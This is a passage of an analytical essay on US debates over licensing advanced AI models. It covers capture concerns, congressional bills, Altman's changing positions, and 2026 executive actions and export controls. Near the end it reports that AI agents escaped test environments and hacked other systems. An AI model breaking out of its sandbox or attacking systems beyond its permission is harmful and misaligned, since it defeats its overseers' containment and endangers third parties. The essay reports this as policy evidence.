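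Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who would soon propose an oversight body, both expressed doubts about agencies. Hawley said they "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the pattern for the past hundred years, although he allowed that a new one might be different. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He said one could think of five failures for every regulatory success. His examples included the FDA, which was Marcus's model for safety reviews, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was Altman's precedent for international rules.

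Their framework tries to answer this with strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. The senators explicitly intended these rules to protect against capture and against people moving back and forth between regulator and industry. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a waiting period before such moves, rotation of roles within the regulator, and a wide range of interest groups in rule-making. These measures limit what experts can gain from pleasing a future employer, but they do not increase the number of experts. Strict rules may shrink the pool, because so many people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them.

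Marcus's plan for reviews by independent scientists addresses the shortage more directly. He also wanted an enforcement body with the power to examine the systems and their data. The framework would also give independent researchers the data they need to assess a model's performance. Outsiders could then catch mistakes that a regulator missed or preferred to ignore. This would work only if the scientists had enough money and computing power to run the tests without the companies' help.

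### Whether licensing would work at all

Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that a government could not enforce licensing. Malicious developers would not apply. Officials could watch data centres for customers who used a great deal of computing power, but as training became cheaper they would have to watch more computers in more countries. Kapoor and Narayanan expected licensing to gain a few years at most. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their plan partly relied on advanced models staying expensive. If millions of people could make them, they wrote, governments might have to concentrate on how people used the models and on defending against dangerous uses. The two sides therefore disagree less about the economics than about whether a few years' delay would justify licensing.

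Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that licensing would concentrate the market. Thousands of apps might then run on one model and share its security flaws, and a job applicant might be rejected by the same hiring software at every company. They said that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture". Strictly, lobbying is only an attempt at capture and may fail. If it succeeded, they said, companies could more easily dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

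The objections that licensing is unenforceable and that it would shut out competitors can both be true only if licensing stops some developers and not others. That is quite possible, because a start-up with investors and a known address would obey the law, while a criminal group or a foreign laboratory would ignore it. Licensing would then reduce competition without preventing the dangers that justified it. But an enforceable licence could favour large companies and still benefit the public if it prevented a catastrophe.

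*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) considers separately whether regulators could define and enforce licensing standards and whether licensing would harm competition. Its broader worry is that a rule may not match the harm it is meant to prevent. In one widely reported exercise, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. They argue that if a model adds little to what is already available, controls on laboratories and raw materials may do more good than a licence for the model. This argument concerned the chatbots of 2023, and it becomes weaker as models improve. Anderljung and colleagues likewise count an ability as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk beyond what people could do without the model.

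Licensing could also face legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment might give models some protection but would not rule out regulation. The government would need to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model, because due process then limits how officials can take it away. If an agency could withdraw licences, as Graham suggested, a company with good lawyers could therefore contest a withdrawal for a long time.

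### Agencies, lawsuits and bans

Critics of licensing suggested several alternatives. One, which IBM preferred, was to rely on existing agencies. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warned that a new "super-regulator" might duplicate or contradict the work of agencies that already had authority over AI. It recommended reports of harmful incidents, and outside audits under government oversight, so that officials could learn about risks and check companies' claims without a huge increase in staff. These measures are cheaper than licensing and give companies no permit they could use to keep competitors out, but incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong.

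Hawley preferred lawsuits, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed a federal right to sue that would allow class actions. When Altman said he thought people could already sue, Hawley replied that no federal law guaranteed it. Marcus said the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would be too slow, since a case could take a decade or more. He added that existing law had gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion.

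Courts are harder to capture than an agency, because a company cannot win over every future judge and jury in advance. But lawsuits, like licensing, have fixed costs, and a large company can better afford years of litigation than a small one. Lawsuits also work least well for catastrophes, where the case for licensing is strongest. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the prospect of bankruptcy may not deter a company that thinks the risk is small.

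Bans on particular uses, like those in the European draft law that Montgomery cited, would not require regulators to judge how powerful a model is. In episode 15, Hanna paraphrased the AI Now Institute's view that regulators should start with bright lines that companies may not cross, rather than with audits. A clear ban gives officials less discretion, so companies have less to gain from influencing them. But Hirono noted at the hearing that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, depending on the user. A ban on the fraud does little to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

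Licensing can be combined with other tools. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* called licensing alone insufficient, especially if it covered only models above a certain scale. In May, Hawley offered lawsuits as an alternative to an agency that the industry might capture. By September, he and Blumenthal were proposing a framework that included both a licence and private lawsuits, so that people could still go to court if the oversight body failed them. The framework would also have made clear that Section 230 does not protect AI companies.

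## How the predictions of both sides have fared

### Licensing in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a licensing law for AI models. Altman recalled in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that after his 2023 testimony he had expected lawmakers to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI. He attributed the failure to the pace of the technology and to lawmakers' fear of slowing innovation.

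Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

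Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, revived the licensing idea around the start of December by introducing the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would also put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. None of these bills is law, so nobody can yet tell from American experience whether a statutory licence would keep out small competitors or prevent a disaster.

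### Altman's reversal

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired it, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to an automatic transcript by Coconote.

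Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised this as opposition to making developers vet their systems before release. That summary is too broad, because Cruz had asked about government approval, which a company doesn't need in order to test its own models. But even if Altman opposed only government approval, he had reversed his position, because the licence he proposed in 2023 was a form of prior approval.

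Altman's other answers were milder. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He suggested that industry could work out the right standards itself, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. He also told Senator Brian Shatz of Hawaii that some policy was good. He said he was cautious because he had learned more about how the world works and was "more afraid that it could go too far".

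Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity in 2023 but had come to doubt it by 2025. "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have," he wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025). He thought Altman was very good at telling people what they wanted to hear. He also disputed Altman's statement to Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. According to Marcus, Altman had an indirect stake through the start-up investor Y Combinator and had not mentioned that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

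Marcus's best evidence is from 2023. While Altman was asking Congress for regulation, OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act, and at one point he threatened to pull the company out of Europe. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) criticized a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules for high-risk general-purpose systems narrowly. A later change of mind cannot explain this lobbying, because it coincided with the testimony. The lobbying is still not proof, since Altman wanted licences only for future models and could sincerely have opposed European rules that affected existing ones.

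In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered a simpler explanation. He guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the "vibes", which had changed completely in two years. Altman's later conduct supports this. By September 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing models before release, and Altman called its review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". He had favoured oversight when senators wanted it, opposed it when Cruz did, and welcomed it again when the White House took it up. Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for its cyber capabilities, which could explain his support in 2026 but not his opposition in 2025.

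The reversal also counts against the simplest version of the capture charge. If a licence would have protected OpenAI's profits, Altman should have been reluctant to denounce it. But he gave up little, because Cruz was not offering one. A leading company might also prefer no rules to rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. That same month, as Mowshowitz noted, a House committee proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Altman's testimony therefore suggests that OpenAI could do without a licence, but the company may still have seen an advantage in one in 2023. Of the three readings, Mowshowitz's fits the whole record best.

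### How companies influence policy

Industry influence need not produce a licence at all. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels of influence most often:

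| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers measure what a small sample of 17 experts believed, not how often companies got their way. But the experts, who feared weak or absent rules, came closer to predicting the 2025 hearing than those who warned of a protective licence.

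Like Anderljung and colleagues, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces companies' influence to policymakers' dependence on the industry's expertise. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that corporate-led initiatives also affect which AI risks get priority. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other groups would also try to influence a central regulator. AI threatens the interests of lawyers, media companies, health care and education, and they might want the regulator to protect them.

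A recent case suggests how much influence the industry has. In the spring of 2026 the White House invited technology executives to watch President Trump sign an order on reviewing advanced models, then cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly led to the cancellation. One concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

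Technology leaders could apparently get a presidential order softened with a few phone calls, but a proposed ban on state AI laws, which would have spared them state regulation, failed. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

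### Licensing without a law

According to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the order followed Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with their partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a classified benchmarking process would determine which models qualified. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

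Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both models for all users until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

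Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's steps amount to licensing when taken together, though no single one does. Combined, he says, they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. The licensing label seems fair, since companies waited for permission and had seen the government take a model off the market, although Congress has not passed a law creating the system. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, Conner also asks which models the unpublished framework covers and who may see it.

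The burden fell first on two of the leading companies, contrary to what critics of licensing had predicted. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its two most advanced models, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval. Customers also lost access. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian institute, as saying that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute over military uses of the company's models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reported that some in the industry now wished for a return to Biden-style regulation.

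Conner worries more about favouritism by the president than about capture by industry. A president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. Secrecy makes such favouritism harder to detect. It could also help established companies in the way critics feared, because the leading laboratories take part in the reviews while a newcomer has to prepare for rules it cannot read. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information about the framework.

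The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has since gone further, setting a 31 December deadline for developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### What the companies ask for now

AI companies have again become vocal supporters of regulation. More than 1,300 employees of leading companies, including chief executives, signed a July 2026 statement on slowing automated AI development if necessary. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for doing so, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". Trump was less impressed and asked, in a post that Solender links to, when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

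Anthropic's draft bill shows what regulation one company would accept. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the confidential text, which Politico published in October. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

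Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that a model is dangerous, rather than requiring the developer to show that it is safe, as a licence would. This is hard to describe as a barrier to entry, since a small company could meet the requirements as easily as a large one. It looks more like the weak regulation that the experts in 2024 feared. But Anthropic had recently lost two models to a government decision, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. Conner, who does not sell AI models, also wants judicial review of any such restriction.

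The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, addressed the cost to small companies by tying duties to size. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. One with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. The top tier, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, covered roughly five companies, which would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. These rules would put the highest costs on the companies best able to pay them, but would not make the assessors independent of their clients, because each developer would hire its own.

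OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal resembles Altman's 2023 capability threshold, except that it starts with an agreement among companies instead of a government licence. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities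 for pacing the frontier* (2026), that companies could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Any measure will suit some developers better than others, so a regulator that let one of them choose it would give up part of its job.

### Whether catastrophe was a distraction

Bender and Hanna have not changed their minds about catastrophic risk since they mocked Schumer's p(doom) question. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), episode 78 of their podcast, they reviewed a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on AI as a threat to human existence. Bender said she thought superintelligence was "never gonna happen". Their guest, the technology-policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, called the extinction scenario "made up" and said the real danger came from the people who build, sell and deploy AI.

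Hanna complained that policymaking on catastrophic risk was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room". Her example was SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, which the governor vetoed. She said it had shut out work on discrimination, labour protections and copyright. Congress's record gives her claim only limited support. By May 2025, Marcus wrote, Congress had passed no meaningful AI regulation of any kind, and he saw no coherent federal response to AI scams or misinformation. If catastrophic risk had crowded out other issues, one might expect Congress to have passed at least one law about it. Nor did the companies press the subject at the 2025 hearing, where Mowshowitz counted almost no mentions of it. Hanna's complaint is better supported in late 2026, when the most prominent federal bills are about the most advanced models.

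The hosts also questioned the evidence that AI was advancing quickly. Hanna read out figures for SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, on which the best score had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. She objected that such tests show little about real work, and Bender suspected that the answers were in the training data. These are reasonable objections to a benchmark, but they do not account for the vulnerabilities that Mythos found in real software.

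David Krueger, one of Sanders's panellists, said that AI was writing almost all of the leading companies' code, which Hanna dismissed as "bullshit". In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). But about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant acceleration of its own AI progress. Krueger was closer to the truth about code, but Hanna's doubts about AI building its own successors had more support.

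Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters (2026) reported in December, citing Bloomberg. Bender describes agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software. Even if she is right, such a machine can break into a computer without being conscious or smarter than people. The hacks make it much harder to treat loss of control as an invented problem, though they do not show that AI will cause human extinction. They also fit Maréchal's view that companies are responsible for what they build. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

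All this is a good reason for Congress to spend time on dangerous capabilities alongside discrimination and privacy, but it does not answer the complaint about access. A company can be right about a danger and still recommend the remedy that suits it best, and senators will have trouble noticing if they hear mostly from companies. Having others examine the remedy matters more when the risk is more serious. In 2023 Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for private guidance on rules that Congress would at least have had to debate in public. Three years later, the leading laboratories were submitting models for review under a framework that the White House would not publish.
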